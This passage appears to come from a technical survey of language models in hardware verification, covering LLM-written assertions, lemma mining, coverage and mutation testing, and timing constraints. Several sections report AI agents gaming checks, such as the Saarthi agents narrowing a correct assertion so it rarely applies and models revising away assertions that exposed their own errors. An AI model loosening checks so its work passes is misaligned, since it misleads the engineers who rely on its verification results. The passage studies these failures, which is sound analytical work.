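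A language model can also write assertions from the RTL, which contains the exact signal names and delays. Zheng and colleagues warn that such assertions may reproduce the RTL's mistakes, while those written from the specification alone are more independent but harder to connect to real signals. Given the faulty adder, a model might write "if the 16-bit sum is smaller than $a$, the output is 65,535". The checker would prove this assertion because it describes what the faulty code does. FVEval includes a task of this kind and counts an assertion as correct if the tool can prove it. GPT-4o succeeded within five attempts on 90% of one group of designs. That shows it can describe code accurately, which is a different skill from working out what the code should do.

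### Revising the code, the text and the properties together

In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, a language model derives assertions from the specification before any RTL exists. It translates them back into English requirements, which the system adds to the request. The model then writes the RTL, and Yosys checks it against the assertions. If an assertion fails, the model uses the counterexample to attribute the failure to the RTL, the specification or the assertion, and it may revise any of the three.

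This helps a lot on average. With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 31.6% to 62.6% on 38 tasks from the OR1200, an open-source processor, and from 12.2% to 43.3% on nine floating-point tasks. These rates come from the benchmarks' own checks of the final designs, which the loop couldn't change, so the improvements are real. The assertions were of mixed quality. With DeepSeek-V4, between 9% and 14% had invalid syntax, and about a tenth of the rest never triggered in any run.

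An engineer with a new block doesn't have those final checks. Suppose the engineer again asks for "a 16-bit saturating adder" and means unsigned numbers. If the language model reads the request as signed, it may write an assertion that the output stays between −32,768 and 32,767, add "treat the inputs as signed" to the specification, and write a signed adder. All three then agree, and the model checker reports a valid proof. This is the same problem of errors shared between reference and design, except that the specification now shares them too.

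A model that is allowed to revise its assertions can also remove a correct one. Suppose the model wrote the unsigned floor assertion but then wrote a signed adder. With the bits for 40,000 and 30,000 as inputs, the output is 4,464, which is smaller than $a$, so the assertion fails. A model that believes the adder should be signed will conclude that the assertion is wrong and change it, hiding the misreading that the counterexample had exposed.

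Agreement among designs doesn't prove that they are correct either. On each of five hard tasks, the unaided model's ten designs showed four to nine different behaviours. After one round of revision, all ten designs for each task behaved alike and passed the official tests. But the designs would agree just as well whether the requirement specified "signed" or "unsigned".

### Lemmas, properties and assumptions

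A language model can safely help with a different task, finding the facts a proof needs. The pipeline assertion is hard for IC3 only because IC3 cannot easily express $r_1 + r_2 = r_3 + r_4$. A language model that reads the RTL can propose this equation, and the checker can try to prove it. If the equation is wrong, the proof fails and the run wastes some time. The table compares this with other contributions a model might make.

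| The language model writes | What the checker does with it | Result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A helper lemma | Proves it before relying on it | Lost time |
| An assertion that is too strict | Tries to prove it | A correct design fails |
| An assertion that is too loose | Tries to prove it | A faulty design can pass |
| An assumption that excludes real inputs | Takes it as given | A faulty design can pass |

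An example from Fan and colleagues shows the difference within a single proof. A controller takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and signals when it has finished. When $a$ is 0, the finishing time must not reveal anything about $b$. To check this, the engineer runs two copies of the controller with the same $a$ and lets their $b$ inputs differ only when $a$ is 0. The engineer then asserts that both copies finish at the same time.

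Ordinary IC3 began with the lemma that the first copy isn't in its "done" state. This is true after one tick but false later, so it contributes little to the final proof. The language model proposed that both copies are always in the same state, which leads towards a full proof. A bad lemma could only have slowed the search. But if a model had changed the assumption so that the two $b$ inputs were always equal, the copies would be identical circuits with identical inputs, and the assertion would hold for any controller, including one that leaks $b$ through its timing.

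*Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models find lemmas, using 109 pairs of a design and a property. Several models proposed candidate lemmas. A program kept only those that were inductive by themselves or had no counterexample within 30 ticks. It then added these one at a time until the lemmas and the property together were inductive. The paper proves that whenever the program returns a set of lemmas, the property holds in the design.

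Of the 109 tasks, 98 were solved by at least one combination of model and prompt. The prompts for 18 of those could include the solution, and excluding them leaves 80 of 91, or 88%. This rate still pools the results of all the combinations, and the designs are small to medium-sized. The models often proposed incorrect lemmas. In an earlier version of the experiment with 94 tasks, GPT-5 working in a loop with the checker proposed 1,053 lemmas, of which 767 were correct, and solved 68 tasks. About half of GPT-4o's lemmas were correct. Such an error rate would be unacceptable for assertions, but here the checker filtered out the incorrect lemmas.

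Su and colleagues applied the idea to processors. Their system, CIll, gives GPT-5.2 a counterexample to induction and prompts it for a helper assertion that rules it out. A bounded check quickly rejects helpers that are plainly false, and CIll tries to prove the others with IC3 and $k$-induction. The loop continues until the original assertion and all the helpers are proved. The model may not change the design or the original assertions, or add assumptions. If it does, the run counts as a failure.

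The researchers generated 222 checks of whether three small processors follow the RISC-V instruction set. Conventional model checkers solved 146 of them within five hours each. CIll proved all 43 remaining checks on two of the processors, NERV and PicoRV32, although one took longer than the time limit. Most proofs needed between 2 and 30 helpers. The checks for multiplication and division replace the arithmetic with simpler operations, so these proofs cover the processor around the multiplier but not the multiplier. CIll ran out of time when the checks used the real arithmetic.

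It also solved none of the 33 remaining checks on the third processor, SERV, which handles numbers one bit at a time. An addition on SERV takes dozens of ticks, and the shortest run that exposes a false helper can be close to 100 ticks long. The bounded check often missed such runs, so the model kept building on false helpers. This used up the time but did not produce a false proof.

The way a model receives feedback seems to affect how well it performs. Peled and colleagues found that their models did worse when shown counterexamples, possibly because the messages became too long. Su and colleagues first reduce each counterexample to the relevant signals and let the model look up values as needed. In Fan and colleagues' system, the model also receives IC3's frames while the search is running. The system solved 10 of 14 hard problems within an hour, including four that none of three other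 checkers solved.

The guarantee holds only if the checker finishes. To save time, CIll proves each helper while assuming the others hold, which is valid once all of them are proved. If one helper stays unproved, it is just an assumption, and any proof that used it is incomplete. A reviewer should therefore check that the final report lists every helper as proved. The guarantee also doesn't hold if a language model edits the checker's code.

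### How much of the job agents can do alone

Some systems hand the whole process to agents. *Saarthi* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the chipmaker Infineon. Its agents read the specification, plan the verification, write assertions, run the formal tool, analyse counterexamples and look for gaps in coverage. A person steps in when the agents get stuck. The follow-up, *Saarthi for AGI* (Kumar, Gadde and colleagues, 2026), reports that the original system's end-to-end efficacy was around 40%.

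The newer version adds a rulebook of past mistakes and lets the agents consult technical documents. The researchers report a 70% improvement in assertion accuracy and half as many rounds to reach the coverage goal. These are relative gains, so they don't give a new end-to-end rate. If the agents can't explain a counterexample after three attempts, a human engineer takes over.

*AutoTrans* (2026) gives a narrower but more recent figure. It adapts 68 groups of published security properties to Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor, and 22 of those groups exist only as English text. Twenty groups, or 29%, passed JasperGold on the first attempt without human help. All 20 came from two of the processor's nine areas. A pass means the processor satisfies the assertion, which is weaker evidence than a match with an expert's version.

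The share of proved assertions is a risky target for an agent, because the agent can raise it by loosening good assertions as well as by correcting badly written ones. In a trial on a simple queue, the first Saarthi system raised the share from 43% with a single prompt to 100% with repeated feedback. The follow-up includes an example of loosening, from a run without the rulebook. The specification required that when a start signal is on and encoding isn't finished, the "done" signal must be off at the next tick. The agents first wrote this correctly. To avoid misleading results, they then restricted the assertion to cases where the start signal had also been on one tick earlier, so a start signal that lasts a single tick would never trigger it.

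## Measuring whether the properties are enough

A model checker may well prove an assertion like the one the Saarthi agents narrowed, and the report will list it as proved alongside much stronger ones. The number of proved assertions is therefore a poor measure of how much of a design's behaviour they constrain. Engineers use several measures to find behaviour that the assertions don't constrain, but each can reach a high value while some gaps remain.

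### Assertions that never apply

The adder's overflow assertion applies only when the true sum is larger than 65,535. Suppose someone adds the assumption that $a$ and $b$ are both below 32,768. The largest possible sum is then 32,767 + 32,767 + 1, which is 65,535. The assertion never applies, so the checker proves it vacuously, even for an adder that wraps around.

A vacuity check looks for a run in which the assertion's triggering condition occurs. Engineers can search for any other situation the same way by writing a cover property, which describes a situation the design should be able to reach. The tool finds a run that reaches it, proves that no such run exists, or stops without a result. For the adder, an engineer might write a cover property for an overflow with the carry-in at 1. If the tool proves that this can't happen, either an assumption is too strict or the design has a fault.

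If every trigger is reachable, no assertion has passed just because it never applied, but an assertion may still require too little. The floor assertion has no trigger, so it applies at every tick, but it permits many wrong outputs. The Saarthi agents' narrowed assertion would also pass a vacuity check, because a start signal that lasts two ticks still triggers it.

### Logic that the assertions depend on

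Assertions can also leave whole parts of a design unchecked. To find those parts, a tool traces backwards from the signals in an assertion through every gate and register that can affect them. This logic is the assertion's cone of influence, and cone coverage is the share of the design that lies in at least one assertion's cone. A fault outside every cone can't make any assertion fail, so low coverage means that much of the design is unchecked. But even a loose assertion can give high coverage. The floor assertion includes the output register $S$, and every gate in the adder leads to $S$, so this assertion alone gives 100%.

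Proof-core coverage is stricter because it counts only the logic that a proof needed. The proof would still work if everything outside this core took arbitrary values. If an unknown bit $x$ replaces the carry-in bit in the adder's sum, the output $\min(a+b+x,\ 65{,}535)$ is still at least $a$. If $a+b+c$ is larger than 65,535, then $a+b$ is at least 65,535, so the output is 65,535 whether $x$ is 0 or 1. Both assertions therefore have proofs that don't use the carry-in connection, and proof-core coverage can show the engineer that nothing checks it.

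Logic inside the core can still be wrong. The proof of the overflow assertion relies only on the overflow detector detecting every real overflow, so a detector that also reports an overflow for smaller sums would pass.

*AssertGen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of coverage for assertions written by GPT-4o. For a circuit that computes the SHA-3 hash function, cone coverage was 89.61% and proof-core coverage was 60.79%. Nearly 29% of the circuit could therefore influence an assertion but was not used in any proof. The share of assertions that passed is less informative, because the researchers counted any proof attempt that timed out after five hours as a pass.

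Cone coverage can also change a lot when a model corrects faulty assertions. *AssertFix* (2025) reports a rise from 33.19% to 99.96% on an encryption accelerator. It also reports proof-core coverage on the SHA-3 circuit, which rose only from 58.90% to 66.07%.

### Five faults in the adder

Mutation coverage is a more direct test of whether assertions can detect a wrong design. A program makes copies of the design, puts one small fault in each, and runs the model checker on every copy. Mutation coverage is the share of faults that make at least one assertion fail. The assertions must first pass on the unmodified design, because an assertion that fails there would appear to catch every fault.

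The table lists five faults that someone might insert into a correct version of the adder.

| Fault | Example of a wrong output | Floor assertion | Overflow assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output wraps around | 40,000 + 30,000 gives 4,464 | Fails | Fails |
| The overflow test misses a carry, as in the earlier faulty adder | 0 + 65,535 + 1 gives 0 | Passes | Fails |
| When there is no overflow, the design subtracts $b$ | 5 + 1 gives 4 | Fails | Passes |
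| The sum ignores the carry-in | 1 + 1 + 1 gives 2 | Passes | Passes |
| The output jumps to 65,535 for any sum from 32,768 upwards | 20,000 + 20,000 gives 65,535 | Passes | Passes |

Each assertion catches two faults, and together they catch three of the five, so mutation coverage is 60%. The last two faults get through because neither assertion gives the exact output when there is no overflow. An exact-sum assertion does this:

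$$A_p + B_p + C_p \le 65{,}535 \;\Rightarrow\; S = A_p + B_p + C_p.$$

It fails on both remaining faults and raises the coverage to 100%. That figure alone would mean little, because an engineer can write assertions to fit any list of five faults, but these assertions happen to do more than is needed for that score.

### Complete property sets

The overflow and exact-sum assertions together allow only one value of $S$ for each combination of input register values. Any fault in the logic between the registers that changes $S$ will make one of them fail, even if the fault was not on the list. The floor assertion now follows from the other two.

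A property set is complete if it determines every output in every clock cycle, given the inputs so far. A solver can test this without the design by searching for two different sets of output values that satisfy all the properties for the same inputs. The floor and overflow assertions alone are incomplete, because they permit both 2 and 65,535 as the output for 1 + 1.

Even with the exact-sum assertion, the set of assertions isn't complete for the whole block. They refer to the values held in the input registers, so they all pass even if a fault makes the second register copy $a$ instead of $b$. The engineer also needs properties for how the input registers load and for the output during and just after reset.

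These extra properties are a small example of the work that a complete set requires. For a processor, the set has to describe what every instruction does to every register, along with interrupts, delays and idle cycles. If an output may take any value in some cycle, the engineer has to state that exception. Writing the set can be almost as much work as designing the block again, and the engineer has to revise it whenever the intended behaviour changes. Exact properties can also be much harder to prove than loose ones, particularly for multipliers. The effort is probably worthwhile for a block that a company will reuse for years, but less so for one that will change next month.

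A complete set of properties is in effect a reference design, so it can contain the same kinds of mistakes as any other reference design.

### Inserting faults to test generated assertions

Hassan, Ahmadi-Pour and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-guided Formal Verification Coupled with Mutation Testing*, pointed out that engineers lacked ways to judge the quality of properties and invariants written by models such as GPT-4. Their method combines model-guided formal verification with mutation testing. Proving an invariant, which is a fact that holds in every reachable state, doesn't show that it is useful for finding faults. For example, "the output is at most 65,535" is true of any 16-bit register, so a checker will always prove it, but it can't catch any fault in the adder.

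Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, also use the faults to improve the assertions. GPT-5.4 writes the first set from the specification and the RTL, and the system then inserts 20 faults per round. It calculates

$$\text{effective kill rate} = \frac{\text{faults caught}}{\text{all inserted faults} - \text{invalid faults}},$$

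where an invalid fault is an edit that no longer gives a meaningful circuit. If the rate is below 85%, the model sees the faults that escaped and strengthens its assertions. Six of seven designs ended between 90% and 100%. The seventh, a memory controller, reached only 36.8% after four rounds.

Some of the escaped faults were impossible to catch because they left the circuit's behavior unchanged. They altered delay annotations, which RTL checking ignores, or code in a disabled branch. In the memory controller, however, the edits changed timing settings whose effects didn't appear within the 500 clock cycles that the tool explored. Krishnamurthy and colleagues group these with the edits that changed nothing. That seems too generous, because the effect might appear at cycle 501, and a real fault of this kind could reach the finished chip. The low score may not be due to weak assertions, but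 the check still missed these faults.

Twenty faults are also a small sample, and even a score of 20 out of 20 is statistically compatible with missing about one fault in six. A model that sees the faults the properties missed can write an assertion against each one without covering similar faults, so it makes sense to keep some faults hidden until the final test.

Larger tests are becoming available. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, collected 83 open-source designs and made 20 faulty versions of each, 1,660 in all, with one fault per version. In one task the model writes assertions from the specification alone. In another it also receives RTL with five faults, and the benchmark then tests its assertions against each fault separately. Wu and colleagues warn that benchmarks which check only syntax and proofs can overestimate the quality of assertions.

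### Assertions written from trusted RTL

*Will AI mess my RTL?* (Homs, Palomar and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on coverage instead. Its program, SVApshot, has a language model write assertions for an existing module before anyone edits it. SVApshot treats the RTL as correct, so an assertion that fails must be wrong or lack an assumption about the inputs. The model gets up to five attempts to repair each failing assertion. The assertions that JasperGold proves become a snapshot of the module's behaviour, and if a later edit breaks one, an engineer can see what changed. An average snapshot cost about half a euro in model fees.

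The model keeps adding assertions until it produces only duplicates. *LLM-Assisted Assertion Generation for Formal Property Verification* (Homs Gisbert, 2025), the thesis behind the tool, explains that the original plan was to stop when coverage levelled off, but measuring coverage took longer than the proofs, even for simple modules. The new rule is much faster to check. However, it detects only that the model has stopped producing new assertions, which can happen well before the assertions are sufficient.

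The researchers tested SVApshot on 14 modules, the largest about 400 lines long. They report checker coverage, which the thesis defines as the percentage of the design's code that the assertions check. The table shows five of the results with GPT-4.1 mini.

| Module | Assertions proved | Checker coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bit counter (popcount) | 3 of 59 | 93.9% |
| Edge detector | 19 of 19 | 73.3% |
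| Arithmetic logic unit | 35 of 46 | 100% |
| Request arbiter | 33 of 37 | 95.7% |
| Branch unit | 12 of 14 | 42.0% |

The bit counter has a single output, and all three of its proved assertions concern that output. Almost all the module's code affects the output, so a few assertions are enough for high coverage. All of the edge detector's assertions are proved, but its coverage is 20 points lower. The share of assertions proved is therefore a poor guide to how much of a module they check.

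Whether three assertions are enough for the bit counter depends on their content. A single assertion that gives the exact count for every input could determine the output by itself. Three assertions that only keep the count within certain limits might involve much of the same code but accept most wrong counts. The 93.9% figure doesn't distinguish these cases. Readers can't easily check which case applies, because Homs and colleagues list assertion files for six modules in their public release, and the bit counter isn't one of them.

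The researchers chose coverage as their main measure because they consider it well established that a formal testbench with full coverage would catch any bug introduced by rewriting the code. But if coverage only counts the logic that a proof involves, a bug in covered logic can still go undetected. The adder's fifth fault is in the overflow detector, which the proof of the overflow assertion uses, yet both original assertions still pass.

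They did test two faults. They inserted the first by hand in a scoreboard, a block that tracks when results will be ready. A multiplication set the wrong bit, which shifted the timing by one tick. The second came from Claude Sonnet 4, which they asked to reorganise the request arbiter without changing its inputs and outputs. The arbiter should pass a request straight on when it is idle and only the data side has a request, but the rewritten version did this in a different state. A snapshot assertion failed in each case, which shows that the method can catch realistic mistakes, but two faults are far too few to estimate how often it would.

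If an edit shouldn't change the outputs, an equivalence check against the old RTL is a stronger test than a snapshot, because it doesn't depend on which assertions a model wrote. A snapshot is more useful when the edit is meant to change some of the behaviour. The engineer can keep the assertions that should still hold, and a failing assertion points more directly to the fault than a wrong output does.

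### Inserted faults and the mistakes that models make

A mutation score is only as informative as the faults used to compute it. Public collections of real RTL bugs are scarce, so researchers often make their own. *VCDiag* (2025) describes a language model that inserts faults from a rulebook, for example by commenting out an assignment or assigning the wrong value. *MEIC* (2024) draws on earlier studies and on errors in its researchers' past hardware designs. Both kinds of fault may differ from the mistakes a language model makes when it writes a design from a specification.

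Some of the models' mistakes resemble faults that a program could easily produce by changing constants or swapping signals. In *EstRTL*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined code by four models on the VerilogEval tasks and found that many faults involved only one or two lines. One model put two halves of an output in the wrong order, and another used an asynchronous reset where the text required a synchronous one. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* describes a decimal counter that should return to 0 after 9 but first counts to 10.

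Even so, the EstRTL researchers judged that, on average, 49% of the errors were obvious ones that a human engineer would be very unlikely to make. They did not compare these errors with a sample of human errors, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But it suggests that a list of typical human mistakes would leave out many of the mistakes models make.

*Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 306 faulty designs from five models by cause. Only about 15% came from poor knowledge of the hardware language. Most of the rest came from misreading the specification, because of ambiguous text, misinterpreted diagrams, or gaps in the model's knowledge of circuit concepts. In one case, the model's code compared each bit with its right neighbour instead of its left. A design can also contain several mistakes. One serial receiver had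 the wrong kind of reset, stored its bits in the wrong order, assigned a value illegally, and lacked a state for handling errors. Tests that insert one fault at a time don't reproduce such combinations.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to notice. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* reports that further training raised the pass rate of one open model, K2-Think-SFT, from 64.5% to 71.8%. The share of its attempts that didn't parse or compile fell from 22.3% to 11.6%, but the share that compiled and behaved wrongly rose from 13.1% to 16.6%. More of the model's attempts therefore contain errors that need a test or an assertion to expose them.

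The failures also tend to repeat. The best of the 17 models, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote code that compiled but behaved wrongly in 6.4% of its attempts. About two-thirds of those attempts were on problems that it failed in all ten tries. Unlike a fault that a program inserts at random, a model's fault can come from a misunderstanding that affects every design it writes for a task.

If a model misreads "unsigned" as "signed" when writing both the adder and a complete set of properties, mutation coverage can still reach 100% with no vacuous assertions. Mutation testing measures whether assertions fail when the current design is changed, so it does not detect a mistake that the design and the assertions share.

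Engineers can make the faults more realistic by using wrong designs that models have written. Zhang and colleagues have published their 306 faulty designs with labels. For a new block, an engineer can ask several models for a design and use an equivalence checker to find two whose outputs differ. If both satisfy every assertion, the set of assertions is incomplete, and the checker's counterexample is an input for which the assertions permit two different outputs. With only the floor and overflow assertions, for example, a correct adder and one that ignores the carry-in would both pass. The checker might return 1 + 1 with a carry-in of 1, and the engineer would see that no assertion requires the answer to be 3.

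## Checking that the design meets its clock

An adder can satisfy a complete set of properties and still give wrong answers on the chip if its logic doesn't settle before the clock ticks. Static timing analysis checks whether the logic meets the deadlines in the constraints file. A language model can influence those deadlines only if it writes the constraints as well as the RTL, in which case it helps to set the standard for its own design.

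### Arrival times and required times

The analyser turns the netlist into a timing graph. The nodes are pins, the points where wires meet cells. Each edge runs through a cell or along a wire and has a delay. A timing path starts at a register's output or a block input and ends at a register's data input or a block output. Because paths stop at registers, the graph normally has no loops, and the tool can work through it in order.

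The arrival time $\mathit{AT}(v)$ is the latest moment after the clock tick at which the signal at pin $v$ can still change. The tool computes it forwards from the start of each path, where $d(u,v)$ is the delay from pin $u$ to pin $v$:

$$\mathit{AT}(v) = \max_{u \to v}\,\big(\mathit{AT}(u) + d(u,v)\big).$$

For example, if the inputs of an AND gate settle at 0.30 and 0.42 ns and the gate takes 0.05 ns, its output settles at 0.47 ns. The required time $\mathit{RT}(u)$ is the latest moment at which the signal at $u$ may change without missing a deadline further on. The tool computes it backwards from the deadlines:

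$$\mathit{RT}(u) = \min_{u \to v}\,\big(\mathit{RT}(v) - d(u,v)\big), \qquad \text{slack}(v) = \mathit{RT}(v) - \mathit{AT}(v).$$

Each pass of timing analysis handles every edge in the graph once. A signal that splits in two and rejoins 30 times in a row can take more than a billion different paths, but the graph represents them with only about a hundred edges. Timing analysis therefore rarely fails to finish in the time allowed.

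Static timing analysis ignores the values that signals carry, so a pass covers every input, but the tool may reject a circuit because of a slow path that no input ever uses. The analysis is conservative in this sense, but a design can still pass and then fail on the chip if the delay models understate a delay or the constraints omit a deadline.

### Setup and hold slack

A register copies its input reliably only if the input is stable for a setup time before the tick and a hold time after it (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *TicTacBench*). The slowest signal therefore has to arrive before the setup time begins, and the fastest new signal must not arrive while the register is still copying the old one.

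Let $T$ be the clock period, and let $L$ and $C$ be the times that the clock signal takes to reach the launching and the capturing register. Then

$$\text{setup slack} = (T + C - t_{\text{setup}}) - (L + t_{\text{register}}^{\max} + t_{\text{logic}}^{\max}),$$

$$\text{hold slack} = (L + t_{\text{register}}^{\min} + t_{\text{logic}}^{\min}) - (C + t_{\text{hold}}).$$

The clock period appears only in the setup formula, so slowing the clock may fix a chip's setup violation but not a hold violation.

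Suppose the saturating adder has a 1.00 ns clock that reaches all its registers at the same moment. The input registers take 0.10 ns to put out their new values, the logic takes 0.75 ns, and the output register needs a setup time of 0.05 ns. The setup slack is

$$(1.00 - 0.05) - (0.10 + 0.75) = 0.10\ \text{ns}.$$

Now suppose a language model rewrites the adder to save area, and the logic delay rises to 0.95 ns. The slack becomes −0.10 ns, so the adder misses its deadline. Gu, Youngman and colleagues (2026), in *LATCH*, convert slack into a maximum clock frequency:

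$$F_{\max} = \frac{1000}{T - \text{slack}}\ \text{MHz},$$

with both times in nanoseconds. The original adder could run at 1,111 MHz and the rewritten one at only 909 MHz.

The slower adder would still get most sums right, because most carries travel only a short way. To compute 32,767 + 1, a simple adder has to pass a carry to the top bit. If the output register copies the sum before the carry reaches the top two bits, it stores 16,384 instead of 32,768. An ordinary RTL simulation wouldn't show this error, because it doesn't model gate delays.

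### Cell delays, corners and wires

The cell delays come from a library that the chip factory or its partners supply. For each cell, the library lists delays for different output loads and input rise and fall speeds. The analyser looks up the nearest entries and interpolates between them. It also calculates how fast the cell's output rises or falls, because this affects the delay of the next cell.

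A cell's speed varies with manufacturing differences between chips, supply voltage and temperature. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis at several combinations of these three factors, called corners. Setup problems are usually worst at a slow corner and hold problems at a fast one. Cells are often slower at high temperature, but at low voltages they can be slower when cold. Tools also add margins for differences between cells on the same chip.

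A result at one corner can be misleading. If the original adder's figures describe a typical chip and every delay is 30% longer at the slow corner, the total rises from 0.90 to 1.17 ns and the slack falls to −0.17 ns. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that an encryption core designed by their agent reaches 3.2 GHz in a 7-nanometre process, but they give this figure only for the typical corner. A company selling the core at that speed would also need results for slow chips.

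Real chips also have several operating modes, such as normal use and factory testing, and engineers may need a separate report for each combination of mode and corner. *Timing Analysis Agent* (2025) describes language models that search these reports for the cause of a problem. It gives pass rates of 98% on tasks with a single report and 90% on tasks that combine several. The models help engineers read the analyser's results, but the analyser still calculates the timing.

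Before layout, the tool has to estimate the wires. Two cells that synthesis treats as neighbours may end up far apart, and a wire may have to detour around a crowded area. Layout also adds the cells that spread the clock signal, so $L$ and $C$ are only guesses before layout. Even during layout, tools can choose between a fast approximate wire model and a slower, more accurate one. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) notes that this choice can substantially affect the accuracy of the timing analysis.

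The difference matters when an agent uses early estimates to decide that it has finished. Wang and colleagues found that designs which seemed to meet their clock before layout often failed afterwards. The agent that ranked first also changed after layout. Some agents had stopped as soon as the early result looked acceptable, without leaving a margin for wire delay. Early estimates are useful for choosing among candidates, but the decision to accept a design should be based on an analysis of the finished layout.

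### Clocks, inputs and outputs

A constraints file, usually in Synopsys Design Constraints (SDC) format, begins by defining the clocks. Without a clock definition, signals have no deadline for reaching the registers. If a language model adds logic that divides the clock by three, the file also needs a definition for the slower clock. Other commands, such as those in Microchip's *About Synopsys Design Constraints (SDC) Files*, account for the clock's delay in reaching the block and for uncertainty in when it arrives. An uncertainty of 0.12 ns would reduce the original adder's slack from 0.10 ns to −0.02 ns.

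Tools also differ in how they treat a clock definition. Verilog to Routing's *SDC Commands* manual explains that the open-source tool accepts clocks that spend unequal times at 0 and 1 but analyses them like any others, because it doesn't use falling edges. An engineer whose design has registers that load on the falling edge would need a different tool.

How much a design proves by passing a timing check depends on the chosen clock period. In *GateTruth*, 56 of the 60 tasks that ask for a new design have a 10 ns clock, and no generated design that passed the functional checks failed timing. The RTLLM benchmark uses a period of 0.1 ns, which Wang and colleagues say is so short that the synthesized designs always miss it. Neither result shows much about whether a model can write designs that meet a realistic clock period.

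The constraints must also describe what happens outside the block. An input delay is the part of the clock period that passes before a signal reaches the block, and an output delay reserves time for the logic after it. Suppose a language model removes the adder's input registers to save area. The signals now come straight from another block, and if they arrive 0.70 ns after the tick, the slack is

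$$(1.00 - 0.05) - (0.70 + 0.75) = -0.50\ \text{ns}.$$

If nobody has specified the input delay, a tool may treat the signals as arriving exactly at the tick and report a slack of 0.20 ns, or it may leave the path unconstrained.

In *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the team gave its agent the processor's timing requirements at the start. They set a target of 1.6 GHz, assumed that inputs become valid 70% of the way into the clock cycle, and required outputs to be valid by 20%. This left about 0.19 ns for logic between an input and the next register, including setup time. The finished layout met timing at 1.48 GHz. The shortfall was easy to see because people had set the target and the input and output timing.

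An unconstrained path has no required time, and so no slack, which means it can't appear in the list of violations. A report with no violations may mean that every path is fast enough or that the tool checked only a few of them. Most analysers can list the endpoints that have no deadline, and a reviewer should read that list along with the worst slack. Verification Academy's *A Guide to SDC-based Timing Intent Verification with Questa One* warns that missing constraints can hide violations until engineers test the manufactured chip. Constraints that are too strict are wasteful, because synthesis and layout add cells to meet unnecessary deadlines.

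### Two-cycle paths and false paths

Suppose the engineer wants to keep the slower, smaller adder. One extra line in the constraints file can declare the paths from its input registers to its output register to be two-cycle paths. This moves the deadline to the second tick after the inputs change, and the setup slack becomes

$$(2.00 - 0.05) - (0.10 + 0.95) = 0.90\ \text{ns}.$$

The circuit is unchanged, but its slack is now much larger than the faster original's. Putting this slack into the frequency formula would give 10,000 MHz, because the formula assumes a one-cycle path.

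The declaration is true only if the output register never has to capture a result one tick after the inputs change. In the adder as specified, the input registers can change at every tick, and the output register copies the sum at the next tick. The declaration is therefore false, and the chip can still store 16,384 as the sum of 32,767 and 1.

The engineer could make it true by adding a one-bit register $p$ that flips at every tick, and letting the other registers load only when $p$ is 1. Each sum then has two full periods to settle. But the adder delivers only half as many results, so it no longer meets the original specification and would fail a tick-by-tick equivalence check.

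A model checker can test the declaration. The engineer writes an assertion that if an input register changes at one tick, the output register doesn't load at the next. The checker quickly finds a counterexample for the original adder, but it proves the assertion by induction for the version with $p$, because $p$ is always 0 just after the input registers have loaded. Singh and Sarma's *GLS Shift Over Through Timing Constraint Verification* describes this kind of test for multicycle paths, where the test checks that registers update in the declared cycle. If the proof fails only because the tool lacks information about the surrounding circuit, engineers can keep the assertion and watch for violations in simulation, which gives weaker evidence than a proof.

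An exception can also be correct for only some of the paths it covers. The output register needs the new value of $p$ by the next tick, so a declaration that covers every path into that register would wrongly relax this deadline too. In SDC, moving the setup deadline by one period also moves the hold check by one period unless the engineer adds a second command. Without that command, the tool requires the old sum to last a full period longer than necessary, and the layout program may add useless delay cells to meet this requirement.

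A false-path declaration goes further and removes a path from the analysis. Suppose a signal goes through one slow block only when a mode bit is 1, and through a second slow block only when the bit is 0. The longest path in the graph runs through both blocks, but no signal can take it while the mode stays fixed, so declaring it false removes a pessimistic result without hiding a real fault. To justify the declaration, a model checker has to prove that the mode doesn't change while data is moving through the blocks. Otherwise a signal might pass through the first block under the old mode and the second under the new one.

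### Signals that cross between clocks

Suppose the adder's carry-in comes from a block with an unrelated clock. The two clocks drift relative to each other, so the carry-in will eventually change just as register $C$ copies it. The register's output may then hover between 0 and 1 for a while, which is called metastability. Shortening the logic delay cannot prevent this. Engineers usually exclude this path from the setup and hold checks and add a synchroniser, typically two registers in a row with no logic between them.

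The second register gives the signal time to settle. A standard estimate of the average time between failures is

$$\text{MTBF} = \frac{e^{t/\tau}}{W \cdot f_c \cdot f_d},$$

where $t$ is the time available for settling, $\tau$ describes how quickly the register settles, $W$ is the width of the vulnerable window around the tick, $f_c$ is the clock frequency, and $f_d$ is how often the incoming signal changes.

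Suppose $\tau$ and $W$ are both 0.02 ns, the clock runs at 1 GHz, and the carry-in changes 100 million times a second. If the carry-in goes straight into register $C$, it has only the original adder's slack of 0.10 ns to settle, and the formula predicts about 13,000 failures a second. With a synchroniser, no logic uses up the period, so the signal has 0.85 ns to settle and the average time between failures rises to about 45,000 years. The timing report looks the same in both cases once the engineer has excluded the crossing, so a separate tool has to check that the synchroniser exists.

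Several bits that change together need more care. When a 16-bit counter goes from 32,767 to 32,768, every bit changes. Even if each bit has its own synchroniser, some bits may arrive a tick before others, so the receiving block might briefly read 0 or 65,535. Engineers avoid this with a code in which only one bit changes per step, or with a signal that indicates when the whole value is stable.

Excluding a crossing can also be a mistake if the clocks are related. *Enhancing SDC Verification in SoCs* traces some wrong exceptions to misunderstood clock relationships. It shows a block in which a false-path command covers data passing between two clocks that the full chip ties together, so the path needs an ordinary deadline. The constraint may have looked reasonable to someone who saw only the block, and a language model given only the block's RTL cannot know about the connection either.

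### Constraints written by language models

A language model can write a constraints file from an English description, much as it can write assertions. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) reports that one such system, LLM4SDC, almost always wrote correct syntax and scored 0.93 for how faithfully its constraints matched the intended meaning. Its accuracy on false paths was only 0.67.

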